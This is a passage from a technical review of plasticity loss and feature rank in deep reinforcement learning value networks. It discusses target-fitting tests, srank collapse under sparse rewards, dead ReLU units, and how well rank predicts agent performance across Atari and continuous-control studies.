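The outcome also depends on whether the test keeps the optimiser's state from earlier training. Adam sets its step sizes by dividing a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Under the usual settings, the first average adjusts over about 10 steps and the second over about 1,000.

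This can cause unusually large updates when the targets change. Suppose the gradient for one weight has stayed near 0.01 for a long time and jumps to 1 at the start of a new task. The first average adjusts much faster than the second, so within about 12 steps Adam's updates grow to 6.6 times their normal size. In 2023 Lyle and colleagues found that a network memorising random MNIST labels could diverge in this way when all the labels changed, leaving most of its hidden units stuck at zero. They avoided the failure by increasing a small constant in Adam's denominator and making the second average adjust faster.

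Resetting the optimiser's old averages before a test removes this shock, so the test measures only the weights. The 2022 definition includes the optimiser's state, but the Atari protocol mentions saving only the weights and the replay buffer. The Atari tests therefore probably started with a fresh optimiser. If so, they would miss any difficulty that the agent's own optimiser caused.

### Network size

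On MNIST, a large enough network stopped losing capacity and began to improve. Lyle and colleagues asked whether an Atari agent's network is large enough for this, which is harder to determine. A standard DQN has about 1.7 million weights, or about 17 for each of 100,000 test states, while the MNIST networks that improved had roughly 1,000 per image. The modest decline on Atari fits the MNIST pattern, but the comparison is rough because a smooth function needs far fewer weights than an arbitrary list of values.

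The 2023 experiments tested network size more directly. Widening the networks reduced capacity loss in several combinations of architecture and dataset, and at different target-network update intervals. But even a convolutional network that filled the memory of a single GPU lost some capacity on these simple tasks. The difference from the MNIST result may come from the harder sine targets or from the bootstrapped training before the test, but the experiments did not separate these two factors.

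*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) gives indirect evidence from ordinary value learning. Larger networks generally had lower temporal-difference errors on both training and held-out data. The paper argues that when a small network trains on large batches, it fits the targets for some transitions at the expense of others. These results show that size helps a network fit its own targets. But the paper did not save copies of the networks during training and test them on random functions, so the small networks may have had limited capacity from the start without losing any.

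### Later tests on other agents

Moalla and colleagues adapted the procedure to PPO. For the policy network, they replaced squared error with a measure of the difference between two probability distributions over actions. They also collected states by running the random target network as a policy, and used the same states for every copy. Because the states do not change, a rise in error must come from the network under test. However, a random policy rarely gets far in a game, so the test may leave out the states that a trained agent mostly sees. They use "capacity loss" for the error of a single copy, whereas Lyle, Rowland and Dabney use it for the decline over training.

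*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) is the most recent detailed test of value networks. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for one million steps on a simulated walking humanoid, a running quadruped and a running two-legged walker. They added random noise to the agents' observations or actions and used update-to-data ratios of 1, 4 and 8. Some agents also had layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer's units, or periodic resets, which replaced all the networks' weights with random ones every 200,000 steps.

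One test of a value network's ability to fit new targets sets the target for each input to the network's current prediction plus the sine of a random angle. The required change is therefore about the same size whatever the network predicts. The score is the fraction of the initial error that training removes. The initial mean squared error is about 0.5, the average squared sine of a random angle, so a network that reduces it to 0.1 scores 0.8.

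These targets depend on the network under test, unlike those in the 2022 protocol, but the change they require does not. That is enough to avoid the problem of the network that can output only zero, because that network would have to learn the random sine values and would score 0.

Bordne and Biedenkapp found that capacity fell most sharply very early in training, averaged over five runs in the quadruped and humanoid tasks with the highest level of observation noise and a ratio of 4. This timing resembles the early fall in entropy rank in the SAC runs of Bu and colleagues and differs from a slow decline over millions of frames. In agents with resets, capacity dropped again after each reset, but by less each time, possibly because a network reset late in training learns from a larger and more varied replay buffer than the original network did. The drops eventually became negligible with resets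 alone but persisted when resets were combined with layer normalisation.

The relation between capacity and final performance differed between tasks:

- **Quadruped:** Most runs that did no better than random actions had lost nearly all their capacity, and runs that kept more of it tended to score higher. More observation noise made low capacity more common.
- **Humanoid:** The same pattern was weaker. Many agents failed under high noise after losing only a little capacity, and some failed without any noise.
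- **Walker:** Noise left the networks with more capacity on average, and runs with more capacity scored slightly worse.

These comparisons use each run's average capacity over the whole of training, so they do not show whether agents lost capacity before or after they failed. Each comparison also combines runs with different methods and update-to-data ratios, which could affect capacity and performance separately.

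In the worst quadruped runs, which had high observation noise, the predictions of ordinary SAC agents also grew far beyond any realistic value. Such a network may do badly on the test simply because its outputs are so large. If it predicts values in the thousands, it has to change them by less than 1, but a single update to its weights may move them much further. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore tracked the largest predictions separately. They concluded that diverging values were the main failure in the hardest settings and that gradual capacity loss was less important.

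Some recent work on plasticity does not test target fitting directly. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) bases part of its theory on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small gradient step on one input changes the prediction for another. If this matrix has full rank, small changes to the weights can in principle move the predictions for its inputs in any combination of directions. But the network may still learn slowly, because some of those combinations may take very many steps.

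*AltNet* (2025) uses the agent's performance as a stand-in for plasticity because plasticity is hard to determine directly while its cause is unknown. But target fitting measures whether a network can still learn a given function, which doesn't require knowing the cause. Performance also depends on exploration and on whether the values diverge, so a low score alone cannot show that the network has lost capacity.

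## Feature rank when rewards are sparse

In experiments by Lyle and colleagues, target-fitting error rose even in games with frequent rewards, but feature rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards.

### Three agents on four games

Lyle and colleagues trained a double DQN, a QR-DQN and a double DQN with random auxiliary predictions. They ran each agent three times on each of four Atari games, for 200 million frames per run. They saved the networks every 10 million frames and computed feature rank on 5,000 states from the replay buffer.

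The games differ in how often they reward the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must get past a long series of obstacles before the first reward. Pong gives +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, so even an agent that plays randomly gets frequent feedback. A sparsified version of Pong replaces the −1 with 0, so an agent that never wins a point receives only zero rewards. Seaquest gives frequent rewards but is harder than Pong.

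The random auxiliary predictions give the network something to learn when the game provides no reward. In the version that Lyle and Rowland used, a separate random network converts each screen into a list of numbers. The change in each number from one screen to the next, multiplied by 100, is an artificial reward. Extra outputs of the value network learn to predict the discounted sums of these rewards from the same features used to compute the Q-values.

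Feature rank was higher when the network had more varied targets to fit, whether from the game or from the auxiliary predictions. In the two sparse-reward games, rank tended to fall, and several agents' features collapsed, most severely in QR-DQN. Rank did not consistently decline in Pong or Seaquest.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with auxiliary predictions had a higher feature rank and a higher score. But the same predictions made learning unstable in Seaquest, probably because the artificial rewards interfered with learning the real ones. An agent can therefore keep a high feature rank and still learn poorly.

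### Why rank and target fitting can disagree

The main results for the two measures come from partly different agents, but Lyle and colleagues also computed feature rank for the saved networks they used in the target-fitting test. Lyle reports in the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that the two measures were often correlated, but that in some cases a network's feature rank rose while the network became worse at fitting the outputs of random networks.

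This is possible because feature rank describes only the final layer, while the target-fitting test trains every layer for a limited number of steps. The test result therefore also depends on how much correcting the prediction at one state improves the predictions at others.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the update rank of DQN agents on Atari. For each of many transitions, the researchers took one training step and recorded how much it changed the predicted values at all the sampled states. The update rank is the approximate rank of the matrix of these changes. If the agent stored its values in a table, each step would change only one entry, and the matrix would have full rank. If the whole value function depended on a single weight, every row would be a multiple of the same vector, and the rank would be 1.

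In games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose during training until the networks behaved much like lookup tables, but it stayed low without rewards. The paper attributes the rise to bootstrapping. In the simplest case, an error along an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue λ contributes to the squared temporal-difference error in proportion to (1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.99, an error that is the same in every state (λ = 1) contributes 1/10,000 as much as an equally large error with λ = 0. Training therefore strongly favors fitting sharp differences between successive states first, which can lead the network to treat similar states separately.

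Table-like updates could explain why a network with high feature rank does badly on the target-fitting test. The 10,000-step version of the test uses each state about three times. Suppose each use removes 10% of the remaining error at that state. If corrections do not carry over to other states, 73% of the error is left after three uses. If each correction instead helps a group of 20 states with similar targets equally, every state receives about 60 corrections and 0.2% of the error is left. The outputs of a random network vary smoothly enough for such sharing to help.

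Lyle's thesis presents this analysis as the reason the two measures diverge, but the analysis probably explains only part of the effect. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues later found capacity loss on simple tasks with sine targets, which are effectively random from state to state. A table-like network should have no disadvantage on such targets, because learning one state's target helps little with another's.

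In her thesis, Lyle also interprets feature rank more cautiously than the 2022 paper, which introduced it as a measure of capacity. She conjectures that it describes a network's inductive bias (which functions the network learns most easily) better than its capacity. She still considers it an accurate way to detect extreme collapse, and one that takes little compute.

### Rainbow on 57 games

The contrast between sparse and frequent rewards is less clear across all 57 Atari games. Lyle and colleagues trained Rainbow on each game and found that feature rank fell after the first saved checkpoint in most of them, including many where rewards are not sparse. They attribute the sharp early rise in rank in games with frequent rewards to the network learning to separate similar-looking states with different targets.

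The two sets of results are compatible if feature rank often falls moderately but falls to near zero mainly when rewards are sparse. However, the survey used a different agent, ten times as many states, and possibly a different effective cutoff, so its results don't establish whether reward frequency explains the difference.

The decline also varied across games. Rainbow made no consistent progress in Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, with or without InFeR, a penalty that keeps some of the network's outputs close to their initial values. Lyle and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they doubt that it was the kind of collapse that InFeR can prevent.

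### Why features shrink without rewards

To explain the collapse in sparse-reward games, Lyle and colleagues used Lyle and Rowland's idealised model, in which many outputs with fixed random weights share one set of features. In this model, each state's features can change independently of other states' features. Φ is the feature matrix, and P contains the probabilities of moving between states.

If every reward is zero, training a single output with weights w changes the features at the rate

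dΦ/dt = −(I − γP) Φ w wᵀ

The factor w wᵀ restricts the change to the direction of w. If w = (1, 0), for example, the output uses only the first feature, and training never changes the second. When there are many outputs with independent random weights, the average of w wᵀ approaches the identity matrix. Training then acts on all directions equally:

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP) Φ, so Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ(0)

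The component of the features along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλ)t). When γ is below 1, every component decays to zero, but at different speeds.

For example, suppose an environment has two states, and at each step the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and moves to the other with probability 0.25. P then has an eigenvalue of 1 for the part of the features that is the same in both states, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 for the part that differs. With γ = 0.99, the decay rates are 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for the shared part and 1 − 0.495 = 0.505 for the difference. The table assumes that both scaled singular values start at 1.

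| Time | Shared part | Difference between states | srank | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.080 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.368 | Almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.007 | Almost 0 | 1 | 0 |

srank falls to 1 when the larger value makes up 99% of the total, which happens when the smaller value is 1/99 of the larger. Their ratio is exp(−0.495t), so this takes until t = 9.3. Feature rank falls from 2 to 1 at almost the same time, t = 9.1, when the difference between the states drops below the cutoff of 0.01. The shared part does not reach the cutoff until t = 460.5, and only then does feature rank fall to 0, while srank stays at 1.

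The important change for a learning agent happens around t = 10. The features are still large, but they are nearly identical in the two states, so the final layer can barely produce different values for them. The remaining drop in feature rank, from 1 to 0, comes much later and removes a component that never distinguished the states.

With more states, srank still tends to 1 if the agent can eventually reach any state from any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. If the environment had two parts with no path between them, each part would have its own slowest component, and srank could settle at 2.

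### What rewards add to the model

Adding a reward to this model does not preserve a high rank. Depending on how the model scales the weights and learning rates as outputs are added, the features either still decay to zero or converge to

(I − γP)⁻¹ R εᵀ

where R lists the expected reward in each state and ε is a random vector. (I − γP)⁻¹R is the list of true state values, so each state's features become its true value multiplied by the same vector. This matrix has rank 1 however frequent the rewards are. The model therefore explains how features can collapse without rewards, but not why feature rank stays high in a game like Pong. A real agent's policy and targets keep changing, which may force it to learn more directions.

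The model explains why random auxiliary predictions help. Each prediction has its own artificial reward, so the features converge to a combination of many different value functions. If the artificial rewards are varied enough, the final features span as many directions as the layer allows. Tang and Munos also concluded from a linear model that predicting random value functions is a sound way to learn features.

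### Where real agents differ from the model

The model keeps the final-layer weights fixed, but real agents train them. A network with one output can therefore predict zero by shrinking these weights without changing its features. Once the weights are close to zero, the features barely change, because their update is proportional to the weights.

Lyle and Rowland simulated the equations in a gridworld with 105 states and 10 features. With a single output, the features changed little. With 20 or 200 outputs and fixed weights, they aligned with eigenvectors that vary smoothly across the maze, as the theory predicts. When the weights were also trained, the features instead aligned with the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which varies sharply between neighbouring states. The model's prediction about which differences survive longest therefore depends on the weights being fixed.

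Real agents also have a limited number of outputs. A double DQN has one per action, so at most 18 on Atari. If the output weights stayed fixed, zero targets could directly shrink at most 18 of the 512 feature directions. QR-DQN has an output for every quantile of every action, and all of them are trained to predict zero when there is no reward. Lyle and colleagues therefore expected collapse to be worst in QR-DQN, as it was on Montezuma's Revenge. QR-DQN also uses a different loss function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of outputs.

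A real network shares its weights across states, so the features of each state cannot change independently of the others, as they do in the model. It also learns in discrete, noisy steps from a buffer that contains some states far more often than others. These differences could speed up the collapse or prevent it.

Rectifiers can make a collapse harder to reverse. In the model, features that have shrunk to almost nothing start growing again as soon as rewards appear, because the update from a reward depends on the fixed final-layer weights and not on the size of the features. In a real network with rectifiers, units with outputs near zero can get stuck at exactly zero. Lyle and colleagues think this happened to QR-DQN on Montezuma's Revenge. A low feature rank is consistent with their explanation, but active units with very small outputs could also cause it.

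### Whether a high rank is necessary

Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently high feature rank appears to be necessary, but not sufficient, for learning progress. Later work simplifies this claim. For example, *Towards Optimal Adapter Placement for Efficient Transfer Learning* (2024) cites them as suggesting that a high feature rank is necessary. The original claim is weaker because it doesn't specify how high the rank must be.

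When feature rank is plotted against score for the games where Rainbow does not exceed human performance, most of the games fall into two clusters. Rainbow scores below half the human average on the games with low feature rank, and tends to score higher on those with high feature rank.

An agent that does well with a low feature rank would be a counterexample to the claim that a high rank is necessary for good performance. Such agents would be easiest to find in the games where Rainbow beat humans, which the plot leaves out. The plot can show that rank and score are correlated among the harder games, but it cannot rule out counterexamples among the easier ones.

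Reward frequency could also produce both clusters. An agent that rarely finds a reward has a low score and mostly trains on targets near zero, which may lower its feature rank. Lyle's thesis describes a feedback loop in which better predictions can lead the agent to more informative experience, which in turn improves its predictions.

The other piece of evidence is a single run on the sparsified version of Pong. The agent won no points during its initial random play, and its features collapsed. After several million frames its feature rank rose sharply, and the agent solved the game soon afterwards.

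This run shows that a collapsed network can recover. The recovery came before the improvement in play, but this does not show that it caused the improvement. The agent may have won a few points by chance, and the resulting nonzero targets could have raised the network's feature rank quickly and the agent's average score more slowly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the rank while keeping the agent's experience the same.

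*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* reports similar evidence from MinAtar Breakout. Its new method outperformed the ordinary DQN by the widest margin during the first 40 million steps, when the DQN's srank was also lower. The paper notes that this timing cannot establish causality.

When the features have rank one, the necessity claim follows from the structure of the network. Suppose the actions have no separate constant terms and every state's features are a positive multiple of the same vector u, so that φ(s) = c(s)u. An action with weights w then has value c(s)(w · u), so the agent prefers the action with the largest w · u in every state. A useful policy in most games therefore needs more than one feature direction, but this argument gives no reason to expect that it needs hundreds.

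Evidence from continuous control suggests that agents can keep learning after a large fall in rank. Bu and colleagues trained SAC on HalfCheetah with 16 updates per environment step. The value networks met the study's criterion for collapse, which requires entropy rank to end below 60% of its peak and more than half of the units to be dormant. Over three quarters of the units were dormant, yet returns kept rising through 60,000 steps. However, the criterion measures rank only relative to its peak, so a network can meet it and still have many feature directions. The result therefore provides little evidence about agents whose features have almost vanished.

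*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) gave three SAC agents 75,000 updates in an initial stage before continuing normal training. srank fell when the predicted values diverged. The agents could recover by collecting new data unless srank had fallen very far, in which case they struggled to learn. This suggests a lower limit on srank, below which recovery is difficult. The paper suggests that in the worst cases the policy may have collapsed too, so the agent rarely saw anything new. The experiment had only three runs, and low srank and diverging values occurred together, so it cannot show which of the two prevented recovery.

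## Whether low rank goes with poor performance

Kumar and colleagues found that offline agents' scores tended to decline as their srank fell during training. But many other things also change during training, such as predicted values growing and hidden units dying. Another test is to compare many trained agents. If low rank does harm, those with lower srank should usually score worse. Gulcehre and colleagues ran this test in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* and found that the result depends on which agents are compared.

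### Narrow and broad sweeps

The researchers trained agents on offline data from the bsuite, Atari and DeepMind Lab benchmarks. bsuite is a set of small tasks, such as moving a paddle to catch a falling block, that each test one ability. DeepMind Lab is a set of three-dimensional worlds that the agent sees in first person, and the agents trained on it used networks with memory. The researchers varied hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

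In a narrow sweep on Atari, which trained only offline DQN with a batch size of 32 and several learning rates, agents that ended with a higher srank tended to score better. The correlation disappeared in a broader sweep that added other algorithms and a wider range of settings. Srank and score were also uncorrelated on DeepMind Lab.

The narrow and broad results can both be true of the same agents. Suppose a researcher trains four agents, two with rectifier (ReLU) units and two with tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1.

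| Activation function | srank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 40 | 0.5 |
| ReLU | 80 | 0.9 |
| tanh | 107 | 0.3 |
| tanh | 147 | 0.7 |

For either activation function, an srank 40 higher goes with a score 0.4 higher. But the correlation across all four agents is only 0.07, because the tanh networks in this example have higher sranks and lower scores. A broad sweep can therefore show no correlation even if rank matters within each type of network. Such a sweep does show that an srank of 80 is neither good nor bad in itself, because the usual srank depends on the type of network.

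Mixing different types of network was probably only one of the reasons the correlation vanished. Gulcehre and colleagues traced the positive correlation to offline DQN agents with ReLU units. The association therefore seems mainly limited to this combination of algorithm and activation function, which most earlier work on rank collapse had studied.

### Three phases of training

The relation between srank and score also changes during training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases:

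1. **Simple behaviour.** srank drops early, sometimes to a single digit, and then starts to rise. The agent is learning simple behaviour at this point, and the drop does no lasting harm.
2. **Complex behaviour.** srank rises further and usually levels off. The agent learns more complex behaviour that earns higher scores.
3. **Collapse.** srank falls to a very low value again, and the score often falls with it.

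Not every agent reaches the third phase, and some keep their scores after srank falls. The researchers suspect that the third phase comes mainly from extrapolation, because the targets rely on predicted values for actions missing from the dataset. This fits the result in *DR3* that feature dot products kept growing only when the targets used unseen actions.

A single measurement of srank can't distinguish the first phase from the third. For example, suppose two agents have an srank of 8 after two million updates. One has a low learning rate and is still in the first phase, so it needs more training. The other has learned the game and is now losing that ability, so more training would make it worse. Both have low scores, so both add to a positive correlation between srank and score, but only the second agent has lost features.

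The phases also explain why a researcher might see no fall in rank, or a harmless one. The fall that Kumar and colleagues reported as harmful starts after an initial period of learning, which corresponds to the change from the second phase to the third. A researcher who stops training in the second phase would see srank rising, and one who compares the first phase with the untrained network would see a steep fall even though the agent is learning normally.

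### Settings that change rank

Gulcehre and colleagues estimated how much individual settings affect srank at the end of training. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised it by about 67, and cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 lowered it by about 54. These effects are large, since the offline Atari networks of Kumar and colleagues often ended with an srank between 20 and 100. Changing the activation function could move a network from near the bottom of that range to near the top without necessarily improving the agent's performance.

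High learning rates can also make srank collapse. The three phases may explain why srank can be low at both extremes. A network with a very low learning rate may still be in the first phase when training ends, while one with a very high rate may have reached the third. srank would then be highest at learning rates in between, and the effect of a tenfold cut would depend on the starting rate.

A researcher chooses the activation function and learning rate before training, so these comparisons estimate the effect of changing a setting. The srank, however, is a result of training. Gulcehre and colleagues also estimated the effect of a high rank on score, separately for ReLU and tanh networks on Asterix and Gravitar. Asterix gives frequent rewards, while Gravitar gives few and requires much more exploration. These estimates condition on rank by comparing networks that happened to end with high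 or low ranks, so they do not show how raising the rank would change the score.

Suppose half the networks in a sweep have a learning rate that kills most of their units, and these end with an srank of 20 and a score of 1,000. The others have a suitable learning rate and end with an srank of 100 and a score of 3,000. The 2,000-point gap doesn't show what raising srank would do in a damaged network, because it fits two explanations equally well. If the dead units caused the low score by blocking learning, a penalty that evened out the remaining singular values would raise srank but might leave the score at 1,000. If the lack of distinct features caused the low score, the same penalty might recover most of the 2,000 points.

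Comparing only networks with the same activation function removes one confounder, but the networks can still differ in learning rate, number of dead units, size of predictions and progress through the three phases. Controlling for dead units or prediction size could also hide the effect the researcher wants to measure. For example, if low rank hurts performance by making predictions diverge, comparing only networks with equally large predictions would remove that effect from the comparison.

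### Dead units as a shared cause

Dead ReLU units can make srank correlate with score even if rank has no effect on score. Srank cannot exceed the number of live units, and dead units also hurt learning directly, so a setting that kills many units can lower both srank and score.

Gulcehre and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches left more units dead and lowered srank. They attributed both the low rank and the poor performance in the third phase to large numbers of dead units. Scores were poor only when srank was very low, so the relation looks more like a threshold than a steady decline in score as rank falls.

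Dead units would explain why the correlation appears in ReLU networks in particular. Tanh units can't get stuck at zero on every input as ReLU units can, so they seldom limit srank in this way. On the bsuite tasks, srank collapsed faster with ReLU than with tanh or ELU, which resembles ReLU but gives a nonzero output for most negative inputs. On DeepMind Lab, the networks with memory used tanh units, and their srank did not collapse. When the researchers replaced the tanh units with ReLU, or replaced the memory with ordinary ReLU layers, srank fell to a small value by the end of training.

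These experiments show that the activation function strongly affects whether rank collapses, but not that dead units account for every collapse. A layer of 512 units with 100 dead could still have an srank of more than 400. If its srank is 20, most of the loss must come from uneven or overlapping features among the 412 live units. Dead units explain a fall in srank only if the number of live units has dropped close to the measured srank.

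tanh networks can also fail in ways that srank does not reveal. A tanh unit with a very large input gives an output close to −1 or 1 and passes back almost no gradient. If many units alternate between these extremes in different patterns, the features can have a high rank although the earlier layers can barely learn. A missing correlation in tanh networks might therefore mean that their failures take another form. It would not follow that losing feature directions is harmless for them.

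### What remains of the original evidence

Given the results of the broad sweep, a strong association within offline DQN does not justify using srank to compare agents with different losses, activation functions and learning rates. Other uses of the results that Kumar and colleagues reported still hold. Their offline Atari experiments compared DQN and CQL agents under similar settings, close to the narrow sweep in which Gulcehre and colleagues also found a positive correlation. The two groups therefore agree about the kind of agent that both tested, but disagree about how far the association extends.

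The gridworld experiment provides a separate kind of evidence because it tested whether the features could still fit the optimal values, rather than relying on scores. Even if dead units contributed to the loss it found, the features would still have lost information that the agent needs. But the result depended on the maze's inputs, so it does not indicate how often losing feature directions does harm in larger networks.

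The match in timing between falling srank and falling scores is weaker evidence. Two quantities that both change late in training will correlate over time even if neither affects the other. For example, suppose an agent's srank falls steadily from 100 to 20 over its last 20 million updates, while growing overestimation lowers its score from 3,000 to 1,000. Measurements every million updates would give 21 points that lie almost on a line, but they would all come from one agent, so they would not be 21 independent observations. Comparing several runs with identical settings avoids this problem and shows whether the agents that lose rank first also lose their scores first.

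### Agents with a higher rank and a lower score

Behaviour cloning kept a higher srank than offline DQN on Atari but scored lower, so a higher rank does not always mean a better agent. One likely reason is that imitation copies the dataset's poor play along with its skilled play, whatever features the network learns. The comparison is only a loose test of rank, because a cloning network uses its features to predict actions, while a DQN uses them to predict values.

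Behaviour cloning networks that lost rank at high learning rates also had many dead units and scored poorly. Gulcehre and colleagues found that networks trained on bootstrapped targets suffered the same collapse at lower learning rates. Bootstrapping therefore seems to make networks more prone to this collapse, though it can also occur without bootstrapping.

Another comparison paired an active agent, which plays the game and trains as usual, with a passive agent, which has its own initial weights and trains on the active agent's data. Both use the same architecture and algorithm and reuse the data equally. Like an offline agent, the passive agent cannot correct its own overestimates because it never acts.

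The passive agents ended with lower srank and much worse scores. Data reuse was the same for both agents in a pair, so something else must explain the difference in rank. Reuse may still lower rank, as Kumar and colleagues suggested when they attributed lower ranks at high update-to-data ratios partly to repeated training on less varied data.

The paired experiments do not establish that low rank made the passive agents fail. Within a pair, the agent with the higher rank did better, but Gulcehre and colleagues judged the differences in rank too small to account for the differences in score. The relationship reversed between optimisers, where agents trained with Adam scored better than agents trained with RMSProp, an older optimiser, but tended to have a lower srank.

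*A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (Fu, Wu and Boulet, 2022) reports an independent counterexample in continuous control. It compares four offline algorithms on simulated running and hopping tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The algorithms are CQL; TD3+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions; IQL, which learns values without evaluating unseen actions; and COMBO, which also trains on transitions generated by a learned model of the environment.

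On a HalfCheetah dataset of medium-quality play, COMBO scored best of the four agents but had the worst features by both measures, with the lowest srank and the largest dot products between successive features. The measurements used the same 100,000 transitions for all four agents, taken from several versions of an online agent to cover both weak and strong play.

Fu and colleagues computed srank from the singular values of the features' covariance matrix. These are proportional to the squares of the centred feature matrix's singular values, so their measure is closer to the 99% rule with squares than to the original srank. One dominant direction can lower it sharply even when many smaller ones remain. COMBO's features also had large norms, so its low value might partly reflect growth in a few directions. The difference in definition makes these values less comparable with those Kumar and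 colleagues reported, but the best agent still scored worst on a measure meant to detect poor features.

They also tested what a linear model could predict from each agent's features. Across nine datasets, the best-scoring agent never had the lowest error for predicting the reward or the next state. It had the lowest error for predicting approximately optimal values in four datasets, and for predicting a good action from the policy network's features in five. A successful policy may therefore need different features from those that make its value network accurate.

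Further tests suggest how COMBO could succeed with such features. The researchers collected many possible actions for each state and compared each value network's ranking of them with that of a nearly optimal online agent. They also compared the actions that the four policies and a behaviour-cloning policy chose. The table gives the results for COMBO and TD3+BC on the same HalfCheetah dataset.

| Test | COMBO | TD3+BC |
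|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the value network's ranking of actions and the online agent's | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| States where the value network picked the online agent's top action | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| States where the policy chose the best of the five actions | 41% | 21% |
| States where the policy chose the worst of the five actions | 33% | 13% |

COMBO's value network was almost useless for ranking these actions, yet its policy chose the best of the five actions more often than any other, and also chose the worst more often. In HalfCheetah such mistakes do little harm, because a bad step does not end the episode. In Walker2d a bad action can make the body fall, and Fu and colleagues think this is why the same kind of behaviour scored worse there. How much harm errors do in a task can thus affect the relation between feature quality and score.

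The comparison covers four algorithms that differ in many ways besides rank. It shows that an algorithm can have a low srank and still score best in a group, but COMBO might have scored higher with richer features.

### Choosing a policy by its rank

If srank predicted performance, it would be especially useful in offline learning, where researchers often train many agents with different settings and must choose one without trying them all in the real environment. They could compute srank for each agent using only its network and a sample of data, then choose the agent with the highest srank.

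Gulcehre and colleagues tested this idea on Atari and summarised the results as regret, which normally measures how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one available. Choosing by srank gave a regret of 0.24 after 2 million training steps and 0.40 after 20 million. If lower is better, as in the usual definition, srank became a worse guide as training went on. But the paper's definition of regret conflicts with how its discussion interprets these numbers, so higher may be better, in which case srank became a better guide.

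Even when regret is clearly defined, whether a regret of 0.24 is good depends on the scores of the agents in the sweep. Suppose regret is the gap between the chosen agent's score and the best score. If five agents score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, choosing one at random gives an average regret of 0.2, so a method with a regret of 0.24 would be worse than chance. If four agents score 0 and one scores 1, random choice gives an average regret of 0.8, and 0.24 would be a large improvement.

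The earlier results also point to specific mistakes the method would make. It would select behaviour cloning over a better DQN because cloning has a higher srank. It would tend to favour tanh networks over ReLU networks whatever their scores. At an early stopping point, it might reject a good agent still in the first phase.

Srank is more plausible as a way to discard poor agents than as a way to pick the best one. Among similar ReLU agents, a severely low srank late in training often goes with a collapsed score, but differences among moderate sranks are less informative. For example, a researcher could discard agents with an srank of 2 and use another method to choose between those with 80 and 120. The researcher would still need to check that this works on the task being studied, since some agents keep their scores after their rank collapses.

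### Later studies of value networks

A larger study of online agents also found that the best predictor of performance changes with the task. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated control tasks at update-to-data ratios of 2 and 16, with ten runs of each. The versions combined different ways to limit overestimation, stabilise the network or preserve its ability to learn. The tasks came from Meta-World, where a robot arm manipulates objects, and the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies mostly learn to move.

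They computed Spearman correlations between the agents' returns and several measurements of the value network, including the rank of the last hidden layer, the share of dormant units, gradient size, and overestimation (the gap between predicted and actual returns). A Spearman correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers, so it can detect a consistent relation even if it isn't linear.

| Tasks | Strongest relation with return | Other notable relations |
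|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Overestimation | Gradient size and weight size |
| Control Suite without the dog tasks | Overestimation | Dormant units, which were closely related to rank |
| Control Suite dog tasks | Gradient size | Overestimation was a weaker guide, although it was highest here |

Rank was somewhat predictive of performance in the Control Suite, where agents with more dormant units did worse and the share of dormant units was closely related to rank. But rank was not the best predictor in any of the three groups. Larger gradients went with lower returns in the dog tasks but with higher returns in the rest of the Control Suite. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance well only after an agent has overcome more basic problems, such as exploding gradients.

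These correlations have the same limitation as the broad sweep on Atari, because each group pools data from different tasks, both update-to-data ratios and all the methods under test. Among these methods, layer normalisation reduced overestimation and was essential for good results in the dog tasks. A method that improves several measurements at once makes all of them correlate with return, even if only one of the improvements helps the agent.

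Statistical significance adds little here because the study is so large. The Meta-World experiments alone include 64 × 7 × 2 × 10 = 8,960 runs. If each run counts as one observation, a correlation of about 0.02 would pass the 5% test the researchers used to decide which correlations to display. Many runs also share a task or a method, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes. A correlation's strength and consistency across tasks are better guides to its importance.

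Bu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing runs that differed only in their random starting point. They trained SAC at an update-to-data ratio of 4 and stopped a run if its loss or predicted values exploded. By 80,000 steps, they had stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant. They then asked which measurements at step 15,000 could predict these failures.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each measurement. This is roughly the probability that a measurement ranks a run that later failed as riskier than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect prediction gives 1. The researchers predicted each run's outcome using a fit to the other runs.

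| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Growth rate of the predicted values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

In runs with identical settings, a fall in entropy rank was about as good an early sign of divergence as growth in predicted values. The share of dormant units was not a useful early sign. This is the best recent evidence that measuring rank can help identify training problems in a value network, but it concerns divergence, not the score. On HalfCheetah, where no run diverged, value networks whose rank had collapsed kept learning.

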